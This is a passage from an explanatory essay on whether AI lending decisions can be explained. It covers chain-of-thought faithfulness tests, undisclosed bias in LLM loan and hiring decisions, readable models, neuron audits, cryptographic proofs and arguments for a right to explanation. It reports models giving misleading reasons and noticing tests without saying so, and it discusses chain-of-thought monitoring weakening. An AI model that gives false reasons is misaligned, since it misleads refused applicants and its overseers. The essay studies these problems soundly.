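Other tests check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, rather than whether that reasoning leaves anything out. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recording how often the answer changed, which they call *necessity*. They also gave the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it reached the same answer,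 which they call *sufficiency*.

| Model | Necessity, judging reviews | Necessity, maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when deleting a sentence almost never changes the answer and the model does about as well without any reasoning. The first result alone doesn't show that reasoning is decorative, because the sentences may repeat the same point. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps that all supported the same verdict, and any one of them was enough to produce it. Deleting one step shouldn't change the answer, even if the model relied on the steps. The removal test for feature lists has the same weakness.

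Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of the maths problems right when it had to answer at once and 96% right when it could reason first, yet deleting a sentence of its reasoning changed its answer only 1.4% of the time, and a single sentence was usually enough. The model apparently has to write something, but no particular sentence matters much. Writing may help because it gives a model more steps of computation, regardless of what it writes. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) cites experiments in which replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler preserved much of the improvement on some tasks. Wang's working hypothesis is that the reasoning happens mostly in the model's internal activity and that the text is a partial report of it. It remains a hypothesis because few experiments have varied the text while holding the amount of computation fixed.

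Necessity also depends on the kind of task. Basu and Chakraborty invented reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models whose reasoning had looked decorative, necessity was 28% to 35% on these reviews, compared with 3% to 18% on reviews with a single signal. Loan files often contain conflicting signals, so a model's reasons may affect its decision more there than in an easy review, although the experiment didn't test loans. Basu and Chakraborty also attribute the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. This explanation is less convincing because they had to guess from one model's behaviour whether its developer had used reinforcement learning.

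A lender can't tell whether a model followed its stated reasons by checking whether its decisions are good. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) compared the earlier steps that each step of a chain of thought logically needs with the earlier steps that the model's output depends on. They count dependence outside the stated logic as unfaithful. On mathematical and multi-step questions, this measure was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

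### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the planted-hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with false reasoning. A few sentences can't report everything that happens in a large network, so omissions are expected and don't necessarily make the rest untrue. They ran the test on three small models and, like others, found that at least 80% of the reasoning failed it. They then replaced the reasoning in the failed cases with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of their settings, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had affected it even though it never mentioned the hint.

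Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. For one of the three models, the chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the models had been leaving the hint out for lack of room, but a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its attempts will also do so at least once in 16 about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). An applicant gets only one letter, so the rate for a single attempt matters more. Extra attempts also hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata or conveyed by a visual mark.

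Their other finding matters more for decisions about people. They traced how the hint affected the answer and found that part of the effect could pass through reasoning that didn't mention the hint. A professor's preference for B can lead a model to write an argument for B, which then makes the model more likely to answer B. The answer does depend on the reasons the model wrote, but the model would have written different reasons without the professor's preference. Whether those reasons count as a faithful explanation depends partly on the definition. Even if they do, someone whose religion had influenced a decision in this way would still have grounds to object.

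### Loans and job applications

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, were influenced by traits that their written reasons didn't mention. The models decided whether to approve 2,500 made-up loan applications and whether to interview the candidates in 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. A separate language model proposed traits that might affect the decisions and, for each trait, wrote two versions of an application meant to differ only in that trait. If the decisions differed, another model checked whether the written reasons had cited the trait.

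Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Neither explanation mentioned religion. The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when refusing and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when approving. Across all 2,500 applications, it approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, it cited religion in 12.4% of its responses.

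Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, and the model may have relied on what it wrote about debt. But neither result can be derived from its explanation, because the same ratio led to both.

Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring, usually without saying so, and five favoured women in lending. Five also favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. Most of these effects were between 2 and 5 percentage points. Every undisclosed effect of gender favoured women, and every undisclosed effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Some models also favoured loan applicants who wrote formally or in fluent English. These traits aren't protected in the same way as gender or race, but they aren't obviously reasons to lend.

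These numbers don't show how often models omit such traits in general, because Arcuschin and colleagues counted a trait as undisclosed only if the reasons cited it in at most 30% of the flipped decisions. Many other traits affected decisions and did appear in the reasons. The researchers also discarded 42% of the proposed traits because the rewritten applications changed too much besides the trait, and some flawed test pairs probably still got through.

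The test was lenient in that it counted a trait as disclosed even when the model mentioned it only to dismiss it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related trait in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In lending decisions, Grok would describe an applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the trait did affect the decision, that statement is more misleading than not mentioning the trait at all.

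### Predicting the next decision

Written reasons can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps predict its decision in a similar case. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to quit. Other language models then predicted each model's answer about a similar person who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

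The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so a model's own explanation seems to contain information about that model that an outsider can't guess. The result also held for chains of thought.

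The score would be 100% if predictors could always work out the model's next decision from its explanation. Even for the best models, about two-thirds of their errors remained. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men.

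When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled more often about education and occupation than about the protected traits of sex, race and age. This is compatible with what Arcuschin and colleagues found, because a trait that changes three decisions in a hundred will hardly affect a predictor's average accuracy. The explanations could be a decent guide to how a model treats most applicants without revealing the trait's effect on those three decisions.

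### The newest models

Most of these figures come from open-weight models or commercial models that their developers have since replaced. Mayne and colleagues expect planted hints to become less useful as models improve, because the hints will mislead better models less often, leaving fewer cases to examine.

Outsiders depend mainly on what developers publish about the newest commercial models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed the documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released by mid-October 2026. None reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's own audits found unfaithful reasoning in all its recent models, though less of it in the more powerful ones. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was less faithful in some situations than that of an earlier model,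 and that Astra was much better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Davies and Bearman point out that having this control doesn't mean Astra uses it. The three companies use different measures, so nobody can rank their models from these reports.

OpenAI's researchers expect the problem to grow. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text are also better at solving problems without writing any reasoning first. Such a model could decide on a loan application without written reasoning and still produce a page of reasons if the lender asked for one.

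## Can models be built or checked so that the reasons yield the output?

A lender can use a model simple enough to read, have specialists examine the inner workings of a complicated one, or prove mathematically that it applied a rule it had fixed in advance. These are alternatives to relying on the explanations that a complicated model generates of its own output.

### Rudin's case for readable models

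An *interpretable model* is simple enough that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use such models for serious decisions instead of trying to explain models that are too complicated to follow. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, she doubts that an explanation can match a complicated model in every case, and she adds that an explanation that did would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are.

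Even a formula that closely matches a model's outputs can misrepresent how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores of COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that includes race can reproduce the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

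Her alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. If clerks enter 1% of those items incorrectly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73), and a defendant who can't see the calculation will struggle to show that a mistake mattered.

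A program called CORELS found the three rules by minimising this sum:

share of past cases classified wrongly + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the past cases. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute.

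Anyone can derive a prediction from these rules or object to them. A defence lawyer can see from the first rule that a 19-year-old man with no record gets a different prediction from a 19-year-old woman with no record.

### One curve for each feature

Three rules may be too crude for a lender. An *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model developed at Microsoft Research, allows more detail by learning a separate curve for each feature. To score an applicant, it reads one number off each curve and adds them up:

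score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone, *x₁* might be income, and *f₁* is the income curve. Suppose the lender's model gives the refused applicant these numbers:

| Item | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.5 |
| Income of 28,000 | −0.9 |
| Four years of credit history | −0.3 |
| No past default | +0.5 |
| Total | 0.8 |

A standard formula turns her total of 0.8 into a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. The lender refuses her because a bad loan costs it five times as much as a missed good customer, which sets its threshold at 5/6, or about 83%. If the income curve is 0 at 35,000, she can work out that an income of 35,000 would have raised her total to 1.7 and her probability to about 85%, enough for approval.

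Statisticians have used models that add up separate contributions since the 1980s, according to *FlagGAM* (2026), but this way of fitting the curves is newer. The program takes one feature at a time, adds a small decision tree that uses only that feature to correct some of the remaining error, and moves on to the next. After many rounds, the trees for a feature such as income add up to that feature's curve.

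*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) stresses that the contributions are exact for each prediction. But Günther and colleagues proved that one applicant's contributions may reveal nothing about anyone else. The lender can fix this by publishing the whole curves.

An additive model applies the same income curve to everyone, so it can't count a low income more heavily against someone who has just moved house than against someone who hasn't. Explainable boosting machines can include interactions between some pairs of features. The software displays each pair as a coloured grid, and a person could check a handful of these. A model with a hundred curves and several hundred grids would still be additive, but I doubt anyone would call it readable.

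### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions, and fixing those improved the predictions more than changing the method did. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, agree with her about after-the-fact explanations but think that in some cases, including some in medicine, the most accurate model can't be readable. They would rather admit the loss than pretend an explanation avoids it.

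Most lending data come in tables, for which the benchmark is usually boosted trees, a model that adds up the predictions of many decision trees, each using several features. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tables, while additive models remain competitive with neural networks, particularly on small datasets. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* describes explainable boosting machines as about as accurate as XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees.

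The loss varies a lot between datasets, though. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common outcomes equal weight. XGBoost beat the better of two simple models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, by less than 0.05 on five datasets and by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. The paper's own method, a neural network with internal features that people can put into words, came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven. So a large loss from one simple model doesn't show that every readable model would lose as much.

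It is hard to know in advance which readable model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting a number. When the task was to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays, no method was consistently ahead, and a dataset's characteristics didn't help predict which method would do best. A lender would have to test several, and some take much longer to train.

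A small loss of accuracy can matter when a model makes many predictions. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong predictions. Rudin proposes that organisations that use black boxes should at least have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This seems hard to object to, because without that figure nobody can tell whether switching to an interpretable model would add 1,000 errors or none.

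Images and text are more difficult. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much better than older methods at recognising images, but says developers can build some kinds of interpretability into it without losing accuracy. One network she helped to build identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. A person can see which beaks the network matched, but nobody can follow how it computes their similarity.

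*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) doubts that Rudin's choice is still available for text, since a decision tree can't replace a language model. It suggests dividing the work. In a benefits case, a language model would extract facts such as employment status, income and residency from the documents. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with stated probabilities linking them, would then calculate the result. The claimant could dispute a particular fact or link.

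Leonelli concedes that extracting facts from language is still an unsolved problem. If a claimant writes that she has been staying with her sister since March, the language model has to decide whether that makes her a resident, and its reasons are as obscure as before. Still, she would see "not resident" in her file and could contest that finding, which she couldn't do if she received only a refusal.

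### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose a lender has two readable scorecards. One relies mainly on income and the other on time in the same job, and each correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 past borrowers. The scorecards agree about everyone if they make the same 100 mistakes, but disagree about 200 people if they have no mistakes in common.

The first card might refuse an applicant with a low income and ten years in the same job, while the second might approve her. Both might refuse an applicant with a low income and a new job, but one letter would cite her income and the other her new job. Both letters would be faithful, and each refusal could be derived from the reasons given, but the data don't determine which card to use.

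Different models can often fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. His example was choosing five variables out of 30 for a simple formula. There are 142,506 possible choices, and many typically fit the data almost as well as the best one. This happens because variables overlap, so one can often replace another, and because there are too few past cases to distinguish formulas that differ only slightly.

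Because many models can be about equally accurate, one of them may well be simple enough to read. This also makes "this was the most accurate model" a weak answer to a rejected applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved.

### Looking inside a trained network

If a lender keeps its complicated model, researchers can try to interpret the network itself. A language model contains many *neurons*, small units that each combine many numbers into one and pass it on. A neuron fires when its number is far from zero. For years, researchers thought individual neurons were mostly impossible to interpret, partly because of examples like a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

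That view changed in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published that October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative firing are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata says the new figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job.

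Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron adds the same output, "John", for both the writer of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, although the two subjects are unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

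Being able to interpret individual neurons is not enough to make a decision understandable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the 92.2% of neurons firing most weakly in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That left 320 neurons in each layer for each token. A loan application of 1,000 tokens would therefore involve 320,000 neuron firings per layer, far too many to explain in a letter or a court hearing.

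The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

The descriptions also don't capture everything a neuron does. Given a description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong firings with values predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the performance that such a replacement could restore.

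Other tools translate a network's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The descriptions revealed that Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity sometimes represented the situation as a test when its output didn't mention this, and the researchers confirmed the finding by other methods. The descriptions also included traits of users, such as gender, that the model could infer from context.

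An auditor could use such tools to investigate a refused applicant's suspicion that her religion counted against her. Suppose a description mentions her religion, which she never stated. This shows that the model inferred her religion, but the inference may not have affected the decision. The auditor would have to find the neurons involved, switch them off and run the application again. If the model now approved her, that would be good evidence for her complaint. If the model still refused her, it might have used her religion through other neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

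Selected neurons are better suited to monitoring many cases than to justifying a single decision. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that these neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also help auditors find behaviour that someone has hidden in a model through further training. Such methods could help a regulator decide which lender to investigate, but a detector that is right most of the time can't show that a particular loan refusal was sound.

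Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and monitoring has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on internal activity, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

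### Proving which rule the lender applied

Some rules are simple but secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed a way to hold the owner of a secret rule to that rule. They call their goal procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker fixed the rule before seeing the person and applied it to everyone.

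It begins with a *cryptographic commitment*. The lender feeds its scorecard and a long random number into a formula that produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the scorecard from the fingerprint, and the lender can't switch scorecards later because finding a second one with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

When the lender refuses an applicant, it also gives her a *zero-knowledge proof* that the scorecard behind the fingerprint, applied to her details, produces a refusal. The proof convinces her that this is true without revealing anything else. Many such proofs turn each step of the calculation into an equation and combine the equations into polynomials. If the lender cheats at any step, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a check at one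 point, picked at random from *p* possibilities, misses the fraud with probability at most *d/p*. Since *p* can have more than 70 digits, this probability is tiny even if *d* is in the millions. The lender mixes in random values so that the check doesn't reveal the scorecard.

The method can also guard against misuse of randomness. A language model may pick its words partly at random, so a lender could rerun an application until it got the answer it wanted. If the lender had to commit to the source of randomness beforehand, the proof would expose this.

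Researchers have since made such proofs practical for much larger models. Zhang, Fang and colleagues built a system for decision trees in 2020. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, which could prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had computed its output correctly, producing a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes in under 15 minutes. In 2025, Yadav and colleagues introduced ExpProof, which lets a lender prove that it computed a LIME explanation by the announced procedure. This would stop the lender from trying different settings until it found a flattering explanation, though it doesn't make LIME any better at describing the model.

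A proof does not show whether the rule is a good one. A scorecard that deducted 50 points for an applicant's religion would pass as long as the lender deducted them from everyone of that religion. The two-part model that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME and SHAP would pass too, if the lender had committed to both parts. To catch either, someone would have to see the rule, test it on many cases or demand a further proof about its contents. The applicant also has to check that the lender used her real income, since the proof does not verify the inputs.

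### Where the numbers come from

Even if a lender published its curves and proved that it used them, an applicant might still ask why the income curve drops below 30,000. The immediate answer is that the curve fits past cases. Rudin says that anyone who trusts a model must also trust the database behind it, including how people processed the data and whether the data covers the situations in which the model will be used.

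A readable model can expose some faults in the data. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that was using the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine, not the condition of the patient's lungs. A doctor who saw "portable" in a list of reasons would notice the problem at once.

Faults in the outcomes are harder to see. The three rules for Florida predict arrest, which depends on both where the police patrol and what the person did. A reader can't tell from the rules how much each of these influenced the arrests.

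Loan records have a different problem, because the lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to her. Suppose its staff approved people who earned under 30,000 only when a relative guaranteed the loan, and never recorded the guarantee. Those borrowers mostly repaid, so the model would learn that low earners are safer than they are. If the staff had instead turned away reliable low earners and approved a few bad risks, the model would learn that low earners are riskier than they are. To check for such errors, the lender could approve a random sample of the people its model would refuse and see who repays, though some of them would default.

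## Why should the stated reasons be the real ones?

Readable models, audits of neurons and cryptographic proofs all cost a lender money. It would be cheaper to put a respectable reason in the letter, whether or not the model relied on it. Suppose the letter says an applicant was refused because she earns 28,000, which most people would accept as grounds, but the model marked her down for her postcode. It isn't obvious what she has lost, and some lawyers and philosophers think a good reason is all she needs. Others disagree, but their arguments don't all require the stated reason to be true in the same sense.

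### A reason she can use

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and the city used its results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the results to them. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses the case to introduce an interest that she calls *informed self-advocacy*. People exercise it when they influence an institution's rules, plan their conduct around those rules, or get a mistake corrected. Her argument goes roughly like this:

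1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they can't realistically avoid an institution whose officials have authority over them.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest, whether they come from software or from a bureaucracy.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
4. Providing them doesn't cost anyone too much.
5. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

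One might doubt the third premise, because evidence of wrongdoing can be enough without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs that involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that score. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position wouldn't have known what to do with the score without hearing why the employers thought the test was relevant. But they would also have needed a lawyer, and an explanation doesn't provide one. Vredenburgh partly accepts this, because the right she proposes includes access to free experts, who could also notice patterns across many people's cases.

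She says explanations have to be true, because someone who believes a false one will change the wrong thing or appeal on the wrong grounds. But the explanation mainly has to describe the rules accurately. People don't usually need to know the *motivating reasons* for the decision in their own case, the considerations that actually moved the decision-maker. Her example is an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 every fortnight, even while she was out of work and claiming benefits. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their cases.

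The fourth premise is harder to defend. To keep costs down, Vredenburgh lets institutions use a complicated model and explain it with a simpler one that gives similar outputs. Rudin's objection applies here, because some people would get the wrong account without knowing it. Vredenburgh grants that some processes can be described only by abstract and somewhat inaccurate rules. When a high-stakes decision distributes harms or entitlements, she would prohibit opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits, she would accept a vaguer account, provided that everyone is equally well placed to use it. She counts credit as an entitlement in her discussion of American law, so by her own standard a lender might have to give up a model that nobody can summarise accurately.

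In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject a general right of this kind, arguing that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh's version already avoids some of this criticism. It doesn't cover low-stakes decisions, and she says explaining why a benefit was refused can't overturn the refusal if there is no appeals process.

Babic and Cohen also think explanations should help people plan, and they argue that post-hoc explanations can't do this. In their example, a law school decides whom to admit using two numbers, an entrance test score and a college grade average. A neural network has learned a curved boundary between acceptance and rejection. The school explains the network with a straight line that fits the curve well for average applicants. According to the line, an applicant with a test score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0,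 but the network requires 3.4. If she relies on the explanation, she could raise her grades to 3.1, apply again and be rejected again.

Some post-hoc explanations show which change would alter the result. The argument overlooks this by assuming that every post-hoc explanation offers only a pattern consistent with the result, as a straight-line approximation may. If a lender reruns the applicant's file with an income of 30,000 and the model approves it, the lender can tell her one change that would have worked. She needs that statement to be true of the model, but she doesn't need to know what produced the original refusal.

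Accurate advice can still leave someone in a bad position. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a government agency that uses a child-protection algorithm to tell parents what they must change to keep their child, such as keeping appointments, giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if they couldn't see why a change mattered or question whether it should matter. Pamuk concludes that such explanations help people reach their goals while giving the state more power over their lives. She wants officials to justify the whole system to the public.

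### What the powerful owe the public

Lazar also starts from the public, and his argument has three premises:

1. High-stakes power to govern people must follow proper procedures, and the people who use it must have a right to it.
2. It meets those standards only if a reasonably competent member of the community can find out that it does. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
3. The community can find out only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions.

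So the powerful owe explanations to the public as a whole, not only to the people they decide about. A good justification of a particular refusal isn't enough, because it addresses only what was decided. The public also needs to know how the decision was made and whether the people who made it had the authority to do so.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, notifies only the people chosen, and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The constable can't prove the appointment, and Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give anyone authority. He similarly claims that people who can't tell whether others are treating them as equals are not being treated as equals.

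The claim about equality seems too strong. If a hospital with a secret waiting list treated two patients exactly alike, we would naturally say that it treats them equally, though they can't be sure of it. On that view, publicity is a way of checking legitimacy but isn't part of it. The public would still have good reason to demand explanations, but the case for explanations would be weaker wherever a trusted inspector could do the checking.

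Lazar's argument mainly requires officials to tell the truth about the system. They should be able to say which rules they apply, what data the developers used, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the decision, and who authorised the people who made the choices. They don't have to explain the model's technical details, and they need to explain individual decisions only on demand. False letters would still matter. If 10,000 people receive letters that give "income" as the reason when the model relied on postcodes, those letters mislead the public about how the lender treats people.

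Lazar also wants the decisions to rest on the right reasons. He compares two people who make the same successful choices, one by following a horoscope and the other by understanding why the choices are good. The first is less self-determining, and he thinks a community that relies on outputs nobody understands is in a similar position. To satisfy this part of the argument, an explanation must faithfully describe what the model responds to, rather than just record the procedures.

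The argument applies less clearly to an ordinary lender. Lazar extends "governing" beyond the state, for example to social media companies that police speech, but someone refused by one of twenty lenders can try the other nineteen. The argument fits better if all twenty use the same credit score.

### The clerk's explanation

Babic and Cohen's second argument is that people want the actual reasons for a decision, and post-hoc explanations often don't give them. In their example, a judge denies a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had a high school equivalency diploma, and gives the lack of one as the reason. If they had all worn blue T-shirts, the lack of a blue T-shirt would have fitted the data just as well. The prisoner might now study for a diploma that won't help, and his lawyers might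 challenge a policy that the judge doesn't have.

Babic and Cohen say that LIME and SHAP behave much like the clerk, and they call such explanations insincere. But LIME at least runs the model again on altered cases, whereas the clerk never asks the judge to reconsider a case. Babic and Cohen also object that LIME gives different applicants different formulas. The formulas can all be correct, because the same input can affect the model's output strongly for one applicant and weakly for another. A formula becomes misleading if the lender presents it as the rule for everybody.

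In another, stronger example of theirs, a judge gives Black defendants longer sentences and cites their lack of remorse, but never cites lack of remorse when sentencing white defendants. Each sentence comes with a respectable reason, so nobody who read a single file would notice anything wrong. The stated reason conceals the real one, which is the judge's racism.

Still, someone could expose this judge without reading his mind, by looking up the sentences of white defendants who showed no remorse. The longer sentences can't be derived from the stated reason, because that reason doesn't have the same effect in other cases. But requiring derivability wouldn't catch every bad motive. A lender that dislikes immigrants might, for that reason, adopt a rule of refusing everyone who has lived in the country for less than five years, and apply it without exception. The refusals would follow from the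 stated rule, and only evidence about the lender's motives would reveal why it chose that rule.

The third argument concerns blame. Whether people resent a decision depends partly on why the decision-maker made it. Babic and Cohen describe a doctor who orders unnecessary tests to increase the bill and happens to discover a tumour. The patient benefits, but the doctor still deserves blame. People can't judge blame from an explanation that doesn't give the actual reasons, and it may direct their anger at something that had no effect on the decision.

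Babic and Cohen accept a philosophical view on which people can appropriately resent an algorithm. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) worry about such resentment in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*. They suggest that a program that appears to give reasons will look like a responsible agent and draw attention away from its developers. Advice about what to change may also make refused applicants seem responsible for their own refusals. Lima and colleagues cite evidence that people blame AI systems that make bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges, but their claim that explanations make this worse is a prediction. If they are right, even a perfectly faithful list of features would be a poor basis for blame, because people would need to know who chose the data, the outcome to predict and the threshold.

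### What reasons do in law

Courts and government agencies routinely give reasons, so lawyers have thought a good deal about what reasons are for. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes. The last column of the table covers whether a respectable but false reason could serve each one.

| Purpose | How giving reasons helps | Would a false reason do? |
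|---|---|---|
| Better decisions | Officials take more care and avoid results they couldn't defend | Partly, since some results are hard to defend at all |
| Due process | The person knows what to dispute, and a reviewer has a record | No, she may dispute the wrong thing |
| Respect for human agency | The official treats the person as someone who can understand and criticise the decision | No, she is criticising a fiction |
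| Authority | People accept the decision and learn what to expect | For acceptance, yes, until they find out |

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that machine explanations fail at or are unsuited to the first three purposes, but excel at the fourth. This worries them because an explanation can increase a decision-maker's authority even when it is unreliable or manipulative.

The case for requiring the stated reasons to be the real ones is clearest when giving reasons is meant to improve decisions. An official who expects a court to read her reasons may change her mind while writing them. LIME runs after the model has produced its output, so its explanation comes too late to change that output. A language model that writes its reasons before its answer is a harder case, because the writing can change the answer. But that is different from an official abandoning a decision because she would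 be embarrassed to defend it.

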